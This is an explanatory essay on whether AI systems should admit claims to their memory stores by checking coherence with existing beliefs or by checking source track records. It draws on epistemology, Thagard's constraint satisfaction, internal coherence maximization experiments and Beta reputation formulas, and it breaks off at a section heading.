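# Coherence versus source reliability as tests for admitting claims into AI knowledge stores

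## What a system decides when it stores a claim

Many AI systems keep information from one task to the next, so they need a way to decide which new claims to store. One common test is coherence, meaning how well a claim fits with and is supported by what the system already holds. Another is source reliability, meaning how likely the claim's source is to be right about this kind of question. The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose a manufacturing firm's AI assistant has stored that a supplier's plant is in Riga, along with a year of invoices with the Riga address and a note that deliveries from there take two days. It then receives a message saying that the plant has moved to Tallinn. Everything it has stored supports the Riga location, but the sender may have an almost perfect record on notices of this sort.

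A knowledge store is any place where an AI system keeps claims for later use. In a knowledge graph, each fact is a link between two named things, so "located in" would connect the plant to Riga. A document collection keeps texts as they are, and the system searches them when a question comes in. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, usually with a language model and software tools. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) defines an agent's memory as the ability to persist, organise and selectively recall information across interactions. A language model also holds a great deal of information in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but they contain no separate entry for Riga that anyone could look up or delete. One agent may use several of these stores at once. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points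 out that an agent's beliefs may be spread across explicit memory, retrieved text, summaries and model parameters. Correcting the Riga claim in one of these places can leave it uncorrected in the others.

Admission is the decision to put a claim into the store, where later steps will use it as a premise. *PACMI* (2026) represents an agent's memory as a graph in which evidence supports a memory, the memory supports a further claim, and a decision uses that claim. In the example, the message would support "the plant is in Tallinn", which would support a new delivery time, which would determine a freight booking. The employee who approves the booking would see a date and a price but not the message. Correcting a stored claim does not always correct the conclusions that depend on it. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes an assistant whose weekend suggestions are still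 based on the user living in Seattle after the user has moved to Austin.

Keeping a link from each claim to its original evidence is of limited help, because models often don't follow it. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave six language models an inherited memory of six one-line notes and let them look up the records behind two of the notes before deciding what to do. One note presented a restriction as settled, which was a ban on repeating a discount in the main scenario and a ban on a cheap vendor with unreliable deliveries in another. In the main run, the models looked up the record behind the restriction in only 181 of 900 cases. When a newer record had withdrawn the restriction, they still followed the outdated note in 116 of 150 cases, and in about three quarters of cases in the vendor scenario. When a model did choose to fetch the record, its decision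 agreed with the current facts all 32 times.

The restriction in this experiment matched its source record when it entered memory, and a later record withdrew it, so comparing the note with its source at admission would not have exposed the problem. The result still matters for admission because it shows how rarely models re-check a claim that looks settled, and a claim that was false from the start can look just as settled. The models re-checked so rarely largely because they could look up only a few records. In a later experiment, models that could look up four records instead of two checked the restriction in 88.7% of cases. But an agent with thousands of notes can re-check only a few of them, so much of the checking has to happen at admission.

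### Four actions and two errors

The assistant can do four things with the Tallinn message. It can admit the claim, after which every later task reads Tallinn. It can keep the claim private, using it in the current conversation without writing it to the shared store. It can ask for evidence, for instance by writing to the supplier's known contact. Or it can reject the claim and continue using Riga. This list adapts the one in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where only admission changes the store.

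Other researchers divide the choices more finely. Li, Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, distinguish checking a fact against an outside source from asking the user, because the two resolve different doubts. A business register can settle where the plant is, but only the employee can settle whether "send it to Tallinn" was a standing instruction or applied to a single order. There is also more than one way to admit a claim. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, argue that a memory layer should decide whether to add, update, merge, supersede, quarantine or reject a candidate. If the assistant simply adds the Tallinn claim alongside the Riga claim, a later search may return either one.

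An assistant deciding whether to store a claim risks either admitting a falsehood or refusing a truth. It can avoid the first error entirely by storing nothing, which makes the store useless, or the second by storing everything. Li, Yao and Zheng count both errors, and their rules call for a weaker action unless the case for lasting storage is stronger. They reason that a wrong lasting update can distort later behaviour, whereas the user can at least see an unnecessary question. They assume this preference and do not measure how much harm each mistake does.

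Whether to admit a claim depends on the cost of each possible error as well as the probability that the claim is true. Suppose that admitting a false claim that the plant has moved costs the firm €9,000, because goods arrive at an address where nobody is expecting them, and that refusing a true one costs €1,000, because the old site forwards the shipment a few days late. If *p* is the probability that the plant has moved, admitting the claim costs (1 − *p*) × 9,000 on average and refusing it costs *p* × 1,000. Admitting is cheaper only when *p* is above 0.9. At *p* = 0.8, the assistant should refuse the claim even though it thinks the move is likely, because admitting costs €1,800 on average and refusing costs €800. If the two costs were swapped, the threshold would drop to 0.1. If asking a question costs €100 and reliably settles the matter, then under the original costs asking is cheaper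 than either admitting or refusing for any *p* between 0.1 and roughly 0.99. This is a strong argument for asking whenever someone is available to answer.

The same trade-off applies to rules for whole streams of claims. Suppose 800 of 1,000 candidate claims are true and 200 are false. A strict rule admits 10 false claims and refuses 400 true ones, while a lax rule admits 100 false claims and refuses 40 true ones. The false-admission rate, which is the share of false candidates that a rule admits, is 5% for the strict rule and 50% for the lax one. With the costs above, the strict rule loses €490,000 and the lax rule €940,000. If both errors cost €1,000, the strict rule loses €410,000 and the lax rule only €140,000. A low false-admission rate is therefore little use for judging a rule without knowing how many true claims it refuses.

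### Four checks that are easy to confuse

Before choosing an action, a system can check several things about a claim, and people often use words like "verified" or "supported" for all of them.

One check is for faithfulness, meaning whether the claim accurately reports what the source said. For example, if the supplier wrote that it was opening a second site in Tallinn and the assistant summarized this as "the plant has moved", comparing the claim with the message would expose the mistake. If the claim matches the message, the assistant knows only that the supplier said it, and the message could still be false. Faithfulness is therefore distinct from both coherence and source reliability, but both tests depend on it, because otherwise they would be applied to a claim the source never made.

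Coherence is how well a claim fits what is already in the store, and it requires more than the absence of contradiction. A claim about the plant's paint colour contradicts nothing in the assistant's store but gains no support from it. The Tallinn claim would fit well if the store also contained a report that the supplier had leased a building in Tallinn and a note that its Riga telephone number no longer worked. With only the old invoices and delivery times in the store, the claim fits badly. Even so, the invoices do not contradict a move that happened last week, because they show where the plant used to be. A crude test that compares the two addresses without looking at dates would wrongly find a contradiction.

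A third possibility is to look for agreement among other sources. How much that agreement adds depends on whether the sources are independent. Two reports are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning of one doesn't change the probability of the other. Suppose the assistant initially considers the two cities equally likely, and each of two sources would report a move in 80% of the cases where it had happened and 20% of the cases where it had not. One report raises the probability of a move from 50% to 80%, and a second, independent report raises it to about 94%. If the second source is a trade newsletter that copied the first, the probability stays at 80%, no matter how many newsletters do the same. An assistant that counts sources without checking where they got their information can therefore treat one source's mistake as a claim that many sources have confirmed.

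Source reliability is a source's chance of being right on a given kind of question. The usual evidence for it is a track record, which is the share of the source's past claims that proved true when checked against known outcomes. If the supplier's logistics desk has sent 50 notices about addresses and 48 of them were correct, its track record on addresses is 96%. That figure is weak evidence of how accurately the desk forecasts delivery dates. It also applies to a message only if the desk really sent it, since a forger could imitate the desk's sender address.

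All of these checks except fit depend on provenance, the record of where a claim came from and who or what passed it on. Without it, the assistant cannot compare the claim with the original message, tell a copy from an independent report or look up the track record of the right source. Jayaram and colleagues ask that every recalled memory be traceable to the trajectory (the log of an agent's steps), user, agent, model or policy that produced it. A claim with complete provenance can still be false.

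Practical rules tend to combine coherence and source-reliability checks. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) allows a candidate claim to be stored automatically only if the evidence supports it, the support is independent or explicitly verified, its scope is clear, no strong counterexample is visible and storing it would not mislead a future agent. Low-trust evidence is a reason to refuse storage. Even careful rules can let errors through. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) treats a memory as admissible until someone diagnoses a fault in it, and notes that this is a policy assumption that does not guarantee the memory is correct.

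### Justification, coherentism and reliabilism

Philosophers have argued for decades about the closely related question of what makes a belief justified. Justification differs from truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes a justified belief as one that a person properly holds, given that person's perspective, for the sake of believing the truth. Someone who relies on last month's contract may be justified in believing that the plant is in Riga even if it moved yesterday. A true belief can also be unjustified. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagines a man called Nelson who arrives at a complex mathematical truth through utterly confused reasoning. Nelson's belief is unjustified even though it could not have been false.

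Coherentism is the view that a belief is justified by its membership in a coherent system of beliefs. Its defenders often compare beliefs to witnesses in court, whose agreeing testimonies can together support a verdict that no single testimony could. In Laurence BonJour's version, justification belongs primarily to the whole system, and a single belief is justified only as part of it. Most modern coherentists do not hold that coherence also makes a belief true. The assistant must decide when its existing beliefs justify accepting a new piece of information, which is almost exactly one of the questions that the encyclopedia lists as having drawn philosophers to coherentism.

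Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields truths. Eyesight and careful reasoning qualify, while wishful thinking and guesswork do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the required share of truths is vague but must be well above one half. The theory is also historical, because it makes justification depend on how a belief came about, whereas traditional coherentism looks at how a person's beliefs fit together at a given moment. Tests for knowledge stores differ in a similar way. A system can check whether a claim fits using only what the store contains today, but testing the source requires a history of its past claims and their outcomes. Source reliability is narrower than the reliability of a "process" in the reliabilist sense, which covers everything that leads to the belief,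 including how the assistant read the message and why it trusted the sender.

Neither theory is a rule for running a store. Goldman says he is explaining ordinary standards of justification, not prescribing better ones. He also leaves open whether someone with a justified belief knows that it is justified or can say why. An admission rule, however, can only use information that the system has. If the logistics desk is 96% reliable but nobody has ever checked its notices, a reliabilist may still count beliefs based on them as justified, but the assistant has no reliability figure to use. Reliabilism comes closest to a usable rule in Goldman's later account of how ordinary people judge beliefs. In that account, people observe which ways of forming beliefs have good track records, build mental lists of approved and disapproved ones, and judge particular beliefs by those lists.

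Feldman and Conee (1985) point out in *Evidentialism* that a person who sees that the lights are on cannot help believing it, and that the belief is still justified. A theory of justification has to cover beliefs that nobody chose to hold. Admitting a claim to a knowledge store, however, is a decision, with downsides and with alternatives such as asking the supplier. A belief can be well justified without being safe enough to rely on when booking freight.

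Someone can therefore accept one theory and run a store by the test that seems to belong to the other. A coherentist could rely on sources' track records, as long as claims about which sources are reliable are part of the coherent system. A reliabilist could admit claims that fit with the store, as long as such claims have usually turned out to be true.

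## The case for judging claims by fit with what is already believed

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis described several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. One such report does little to raise the probability of what it describes. But false witnesses could tell so many different stories that they would rarely tell the same one, so when witnesses agree, the best explanation is that they are telling the truth. Lewis, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares chance agreement to repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a huge lot. The same reasoning applies to the supplier's plant. If two people who know nothing about a move each pick one of 50 towns at random, they have a 1 in 50 chance of naming the same one. When two independent messages both name Tallinn, the assistant therefore has some reason to believe them, even without a track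 record for either sender.

Lewis thought that each report must have a little credibility of its own before agreement can increase it. Laurence BonJour rejected this condition in 1985, holding that enough agreement among independent witnesses can be explained only by their telling the truth, even if nobody had reason to trust them beforehand. Proofs in probability theory have since supported Lewis's condition, at least under the usual definitions of independence and credibility.

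A store mostly holds different claims that bear on one another, so coherence has to cover more than repetition. For Lewis, a set of claims is coherent if each claim is more probable given all the others. Suppose the store holds a letter ending the Riga lease, a note that the Riga telephone is dead and an invoice with a Tallinn address. Any two of these make the third more likely, though they don't logically imply it.

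BonJour's account has five criteria. A coherent system must be logically consistent. It should also be probabilistically consistent, so it loses coherence if it contains a claim that its other beliefs make very unlikely. Inferential connections between beliefs add coherence, and stronger ones add more. Coherence falls if the system splits into parts with few connections between them, or if it contains anomalies that nothing in it explains, such as a Tallinn postmark on a parcel from a plant supposedly in Riga. BonJour says little about how to combine the criteria into one score, which a program would need. According to the encyclopedia, a larger system will also usually have more connections. A store could therefore seem more coherent just because it had grown, unless the score divides the number of connections by the number of beliefs.

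Fit can also guide what to give up when claims conflict. W. V. Quine, who with J. S. Ullian described beliefs as a web, recommended disturbing the existing system as little as possible. Formal theories of belief revision later built on a similar idea. If one message reports the move to Tallinn, accepting it means changing the address, the delivery time and perhaps the customs paperwork, while rejecting it means discarding one message, so keeping Riga is the smaller change. If a parcel to Riga then comes back undelivered and the next two invoices have a Tallinn address, keeping Riga means explaining away four pieces of evidence, and accepting the move may then be the smaller change.

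There are also practical reasons to check a claim's content. The source is often unknown. An address may sit in an unsigned spreadsheet or in a summary that merged several messages, and a language model's weights do not record which text a given fact came from. A new supplier has a name but no track record. Even a well-documented source's record gives limited help in finding that source's mistakes. A test based only on the logistics desk's record gives every notice the same 96% and cannot pick out the few wrong ones. Checking their content might, since a notice that combines a Tallinn street with a Latvian postcode contains a mistake however good the sender's record is.

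### Coherence as constraint satisfaction

The philosopher Paul Thagard defined coherence in a way that a computer can calculate. In his theory of explanatory coherence, a hypothesis coheres with the evidence it explains, and two hypotheses that together explain something cohere with each other. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker the coherence. Contradictory claims are incoherent with each other, and so are unconnected hypotheses that each explain the same thing.

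Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, give this idea an exact form. Two claims that fit together have a positive constraint between them, and two that resist fitting together have a negative one. Each constraint has a weight. The task is to divide the claims into an accepted set and a rejected set. A division satisfies a positive constraint if it accepts both claims or rejects both, and a negative constraint if it accepts only one. The most coherent division has the greatest total weight of satisfied constraints.

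Suppose the assistant has to sort seven items. Two are the rival claims that the plant has moved to Tallinn and that it is still in Riga. The move would explain a recent invoice with a Tallinn address and a letter ending the Riga lease. The Riga claim would explain three notes containing the Riga address, which someone copied into them from one old web page. This gives five positive constraints, one between each claim and each item it would explain, and one negative constraint between the two claims. Each constraint has a weight of 1.

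If the assistant accepts the Tallinn claim, the invoice and the letter, and rejects the Riga claim and its three notes, it satisfies all six constraints. Rejecting the Riga claim and its notes together satisfies the positive constraints between them, because a positive constraint requires only that both items be accepted or both rejected. If the assistant accepts the Riga claim and the notes instead, it also satisfies all six, so the three notes give Riga no advantage over the two documents for Tallinn.

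Changing the weights would not break this tie. In any problem of this form, swapping the accepted and rejected sets does not change which pairs are in the same set, so the total stays the same. In a store without contradictions, rejecting everything therefore scores as well as accepting everything.

Coherentists have long faced the same difficulty with whole systems of belief. According to the alternative-systems objection, any coherent system could have equally coherent rivals that are incompatible with it, so coherence cannot show which one is true. According to the isolation objection, fit among beliefs need not reveal anything about the world outside them. An AI system faces both problems when its store contains a coherent false cluster, a group of false claims that support one another. For example, a forged invoice, a forged lease letter and a false notice of a move could fit together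 perfectly.

### Giving observations some credit

The usual reply is to give some beliefs a special role because they are close to experience. In Thagard's theory, observation reports have some acceptability of their own. Thagard and Verbeurgt call this a discriminating coherence problem, in which observations are favoured but their acceptance still depends on how well they fit with everything else. In a foundational problem, the favoured claims are accepted outright. Philosophers often classify the reply as weak foundationalism, since it gives some beliefs support that does not come from coherence.

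A simple version of this rule adds 0.2 to the total for each observation the assistant accepts, so the outcome depends on which items count as observations.

| What the assistant accepts | Constraints only | Only the invoice and letter count as observations | The three notes count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn claim, invoice and letter | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Riga claim and three notes | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
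| All seven items | 5.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 |

If only the invoice and the letter count, Tallinn wins. If the notes count too, Riga wins because it has three observations against two, even though all three notes repeat one old page. Merging the notes into one would leave four constraints and put Tallinn ahead again, by 4.4 to 4.2. But the assistant can merge them only if it knows they came from the same page, so even a test of fit needs provenance.

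This reply seems to bring in source reliability. Thagard and Verbeurgt justify the special treatment of observations by arguing that observation and experiment involve causal interaction with the world. That is a reason to trust a claim because of how it arose, not how well it fits. The concession is limited, since a rule can give every observation the same small credit without checking anyone's track record, and the rest of the store can still outweigh it. But the concession is larger for an AI assistant than for a person looking at a building, because the assistant has seen neither plant. It has an invoice from the supplier's accounts department, a letter from a landlord and copies of a web page. These are all reports from someone else, so deciding which of them count as observations means deciding which sources to trust.

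The calculation is also hard. One hundred claims can be divided into accepted and rejected in about 1.27 × 10³⁰ ways, and Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that finding the best division is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Good approximations exist. One guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible total, and a neural-network method gave equivalent results in their comparisons, except in how it handled ties.

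The simplest method takes the claims one at a time and accepts or rejects each, depending on which satisfies more constraints so far. Its results depend heavily on the order of the claims, and it can accept the weaker of two rival hypotheses because it came first. A knowledge store that makes a final decision on each claim as it arrives works much the same way. If the three Riga notes arrive in January and the Tallinn documents in March, the assistant may reject the documents one by one because they don't fit what it has already accepted. To avoid this, it would have to reconsider old claims when new ones arrive.

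### Internal coherence maximization

The strongest recent evidence for using coherence to judge claims in AI comes from a method for labelling them as true or false. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), which uses a pretrained language model that has learned to predict text but has not been trained further as an assistant. Given a batch of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to school mathematics problems, ICM searches for the set of labels in which the model can best predict each label from all the others.

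The score has two parts. Mutual predictability is the sum, over all the claims, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a claim's label after seeing every other claim with its label. The second part counts logical inconsistencies, such as labelling two different answers to one problem as true. The total score is

*U* = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of inconsistencies),

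where α sets the balance between the two and usually starts at 50.

The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step the program picks a claim, gives it the label that is most probable under the model given the other labels, and repairs any inconsistency this creates, changing older labels if necessary. It keeps the result if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes still keeps the result, which helps it recover from poor early choices, but it does this less often as the search goes on. In a test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, starting with entirely wrong labels caused only a moderate drop in accuracy.

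Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the labels and measured how well they judged new examples. With ICM labels, accuracy was 77.0% on the mathematics problems and 90.9% on TruthfulQA, compared with 78.1% and 92.0% with the correct labels. On Alpaca, where the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies, ICM labels gave 68.0% and labels from human annotators gave 65.5%. The human training labels were fairly noisy, however, because each example had only one annotation, while the test answers came from a majority vote of four people. The gap was much wider on the task of telling which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM and training on the correct labels both reached about 80%, while the human annotators scored 60%.

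The team also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched a version trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

Coherence seems to matter here beyond the accuracy of individual labels. When Wen and colleagues replaced the ICM labels with randomly altered ones of equal accuracy, the models performed substantially worse. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same when models had to predict the opinions of particular groups, such as the people of one country. ICM labels gave 71.7% accuracy on an international opinion survey and correct labels gave 71.2%, while labels as accurate as the ICM ones but less coherent did about eight points worse than ICM. This shows that coherent examples are better for teaching a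 model a general pattern, but not that a coherent set contains more true claims, because the experiment held accuracy equal.

### What breaks the tie in a language model

Thagard's example shows that fit alone cannot choose between a set of labels and its exact reverse. Contrast-consistent search, an earlier method of finding truth in language models, has the same problem. It finds a direction inside the model that separates statements from their negations but cannot determine which side is true, so Wen and colleagues scored it on whichever of the two answers was more accurate. ICM avoids the problem because the pretrained model already associates the word "True" with some claims more than others. In their illustration, the model assigns a higher probability to "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" both being true than to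 both being false.

The information that breaks the tie therefore comes from the model's training text. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make a general argument for this in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under a starting model, so the model could describe a coherent set in few bits. They prove that a lower bound on worst-case accuracy is highest when the starting model is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. A pretrained model is usually the closest one available. On this account, coherence works to the extent that the model's background knowledge is good. That knowledge comes from what many writers got right or wrong, so the method depends on the reliability of sources that it never identifies.

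Their experiments suggest that fit can still reveal falsehoods that a direct judgment misses. GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, and a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, judged them. The judge gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it assessed them directly, but the honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how much seeing some solutions in a group helped the judge predict the others.

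Pushing coherence too far can make answers less accurate. Qiu and colleagues repeatedly had a small model revise its answers to 100 mathematics problems in light of its other answers. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, but accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, so runs typically ended well below their peak. In early trials, some runs collapsed into a narrow set of answers that were highly coherent and often wrong. Mixing in answers that the model gave without seeing the others made these collapses less common.

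Other researchers have questioned how much of ICM's success comes from its search for coherence. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that a few randomly labelled examples alone closed 53–93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones, probably because even wrongly labelled examples show the model what the task is. A simple method that fed the model's predictions back as examples and removed contradictions closed 83–100% of the gap, without directly maximizing mutual predictability. They also found that the consistency check for TruthfulQA uses the correct labels to decide which answers must match, which may have inflated ICM's score there. When they ran the official code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. It is therefore useful that Mahbub and colleagues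 got ICM to work on other data and with several families of models, although it made one small model worse on three of four datasets.

A more basic limit is that the most coherent pattern may concern something other than truth. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun was not part of the model's concept of a good poem. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when another pattern stands out more than truth. They did not test ICM itself, but they tested several other techniques, including the feedback method, which gives labels of similar accuracy to ICM's and needs much less compute. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct,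 almost every technique produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The team's shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that on a mixture of mathematics and political opinions, the feedback method ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

Canavan and colleagues also studied the case where bad examples are rare, which any admission rule will face if most incoming claims are true. They asked models to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after seeing unlabelled examples that were at least 99% safe. They measured how often each method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where guessing would score 50%. Only one method scored above 75%. It had learned from correctly labelled examples of an easier task and reached 87%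 with the larger of two models.

A company's store is full of facts that a pretrained model probably has no information about, such as the supplier's address. The model's general knowledge can help it infer that an ended lease suggests a move, but evidence about this particular plant has to come from the store or from outside. To test a way of deciding when to look outside, Mahbub and colleagues collected human labels for the questions on which a model was least certain of a group's views. This improved the model's predictions more than the same number of labels on arbitrary questions. An assistant could use fit similarly, responding to the poor match between the Tallinn message and the old Riga invoices by writing to the supplier instead of rejecting the message.

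## The case for judging claims by the record of their source

Writing to the supplier helps only if the supplier's answer is likely to be true. The best-known philosophical basis for judging claims by their source is reliabilism, which ties a belief's justification to how often the process that produced it yields true beliefs. In his 1979 paper, Goldman adds that the more reliable the process is, the better justified the belief. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it in the distance, because people identify what they see correctly more often up close.

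Memory and reasoning need a different standard, since even flawless reasoning can reach a false conclusion from false premises. Goldman calls such a process conditionally reliable if enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. A belief it produces is justified only if the beliefs it started from were justified too. An AI assistant that stores a message and later works out a delivery time from it uses such processes, so the reliability of its result depends on the sender's reliability, however well it stores and calculates.

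Goldman's paper counts only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process, so applying reliabilism to senders means extending it. One can treat accepting reports from a certain sort of sender as the process, which is reliable if such senders usually tell the truth. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, similarly extends reliabilism to institutions. For example, students get most of their abstract knowledge from textbooks and classrooms, and they trust that others have checked it.

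### Whether trust needs a reason

Philosophers call what other people tell us testimony. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes David Hume's remark that no kind of reasoning is more common or more useful than reasoning from it. Reductionists, who follow Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable, and that those reasons cannot themselves rest on testimony. Modern followers of Thomas Reid, such as C. A. J. Coady, hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is a reason to doubt it.

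The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* collects examples that each side uses to argue that the other's rule about whether a hearer needs reasons to trust a speaker gives absurd results. If no reasons are needed, a reader may believe a random blogger, or a notebook dropped by aliens that seems to report, in English, that tigers have eaten some of their friends. But requiring reasons would mean that a three-year-old cannot learn from a parent, and that a traveller in a new country cannot justifiably believe a stranger's directions to a hotel. Checking people's reliability can also be circular, since someone may have to ask Bill about Alice, Carly about Bill, and then Alice about Carly.

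Local reductionists avoid the circle by looking for reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion. If a friend says he has a new puppy, I can go to his house and see it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggests that children may start out this way, since they can see the cat an adult is talking about and see that the adult is looking at it.

Reid's argument for trusting by default is hard to apply to an AI assistant's inbox. He held that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth, to believe what others tell them and to sense when someone is untrustworthy. A script that sends a thousand invented notices has no disposition to tell the truth. Goldman points out that default trust also doesn't help when two senders disagree, because a hearer cannot believe both. Evidence about the speaker can also quickly override it. In one of Goldman's examples, a man resting in a parked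 car with his eyes closed hears someone describe the passing traffic, then opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

In practice, the dispute is about how to treat a sender when nothing is known about them. Presuming honesty might be enough for using a claim in one conversation, but not for the freight booking discussed earlier, where admitting the claim is worthwhile only if its probability of being true is above 0.9.

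### How a novice can check an expert

Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence, including the experts' arguments, credentials and biases, and suggests that track records may be the best. But a novice apparently cannot tell whether an expert's past answers were right without already knowing the subject.

His solution is that a claim only experts can judge today may become one that anyone can judge later. Few people in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Likewise, someone who cannot diagnose a faulty air-conditioning system can tell whether it works after the repair. A long run of successes is also unlikely to be luck when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of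 thousands. Someone guessing which of 50 towns each of two addresses is in would get both right once in 2,500 attempts on average, but would get two yes-or-no questions right once in four.

Goldman concedes that novices often cannot get track records. A juror, for example, cannot investigate the rival witnesses. But once a few experts have proved themselves, a novice can also place some trust in the people those experts have trained or recommend.

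Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, simulated a community that learns whom to trust from outcomes alone. They used real judgments from 376 people, who had each estimated the probability that 1,200 general-knowledge claims were true. Each simulated agent had one person's judgments and an urn that initially held one ticket for every agent. In each round, an agent picked a claim at random and drew a ticket to decide whom to consult. The agent then learned whether the claim was true and added a ticket for whichever of the two had given the more accurate probability. Over up to 1,000 rounds, the agents increasingly consulted the people who were most accurate overall, and they got there faster when they pooled their tickets. Outcomes can therefore be enough to find good sources, but these agents learned the right answer after every round, while a company may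 wait months to find out whether a notice was correct, or may never find out.

### Turning a record into a number

The simplest estimate of a source's reliability is the share of its past claims that were correct. This works badly for short records, since a source that has made only two claims, both correct, would score 100%. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) offers a standard correction, designed for rating traders in online markets.

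Suppose that at the start every level of accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Each correct report makes the high levels more likely, and each wrong one makes the low levels more likely. After *r* correct reports and *s* wrong ones, the relative likelihood of an accuracy *p* is *p*^*r* × (1 − *p*)^*s*. This curve is called a Beta distribution, and its average is

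estimated reliability = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

The formula works as if every source started with one right answer and one wrong one. The standard deviation of the curve measures how uncertain the estimate still is.

| Record | Share correct | Estimated reliability | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | none | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 2 right out of 2 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 7 right out of 8 | 88% | 0.80 | 0.12 |
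| 18 right out of 20 | 90% | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 48 right out of 50 | 96% | 0.94 | 0.03 |

A source with 18 correct claims out of 20 scores 19/22, or about 0.86, and ranks above one with 2 out of 2, which scores 3/4, or 0.75. The supplier's logistics desk, with 48 correct address notices out of 50, passes the 0.9 threshold for the freight booking. A new source would need nine correct notices in a row to pass it.

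A store has to keep separate records for separate subjects. Your friends, in the encyclopedia's example, are probably very reliable about which music they like and less so about politics. Suppose the logistics desk has also forecast 20 delivery dates and got 12 right. A single record of 60 out of 70 would give it an estimated reliability of 0.85 on both subjects, while separate records give it 0.94 on addresses and 0.59 on dates. Using the single figure would make the assistant refuse good addresses and rely too much on the dates. But splitting the record leaves fewer reports in each part, which makes the estimates less certain.

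Older results must also count for less than recent ones, because a desk that was careful under one manager may become careless under the next. Jøsang and Ismail multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 before adding each new report. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives an example with a factor of 0.5. After five good results in a row, the ordinary formula gives 0.86 and the version with forgetting gives 0.75. One bad result then lowers the first figure to 0.75 and the second to just under 0.5.

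Forgetting makes the estimate respond faster but limits how high it can go. With a factor of 0.9, the weights of past reports (1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on) add up to less than 10, so even a source that is always right cannot score above 11/12, or 0.92. With a factor of 0.7 the limit is 0.81, and no source could qualify for the freight booking. ElSalamouny and colleagues add that forgetting is a mistake if a source's accuracy never changes. They cite a rule of thumb that sets the factor at 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is roughly the number of reports over which the source's behaviour stays steady. They found no published method for estimating *m*.

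### What a record can do that fit cannot

A source's good record can justify admitting a claim that conflicts with almost everything in the store. A coherence test that heavily weights the Riga invoices will reject the Tallinn message, but the logistics desk's record of 0.94 is enough to admit it. This matters because the most valuable messages often report a change.

The advantage shrinks if the record consists mostly of routine notices. Suppose 45 of the desk's 50 notices correctly confirmed an address that the firm already had. The other five announced a move, and three were right. The desk's estimated reliability on moves is then 4/7, or 0.57. The assistant should therefore count announcements of change separately when it has enough of them.

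The other main advantage is that the store does not have to be right already. Suppose the old web page behind the Riga notes was wrong from the start. A test of fit would protect the mistake, and each new claim admitted for agreeing with it would make it harder to remove. The desk's record does not depend on what the store contains about Riga, as long as the outcomes it records come from outside the store, such as whether a parcel arrived. If the assistant marks a notice as wrong because it contradicts the stored address, the assistant is testing for fit again. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports that people do something similar, revising their trust in a source according to how expected its claim is.

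### Which record belongs to the source

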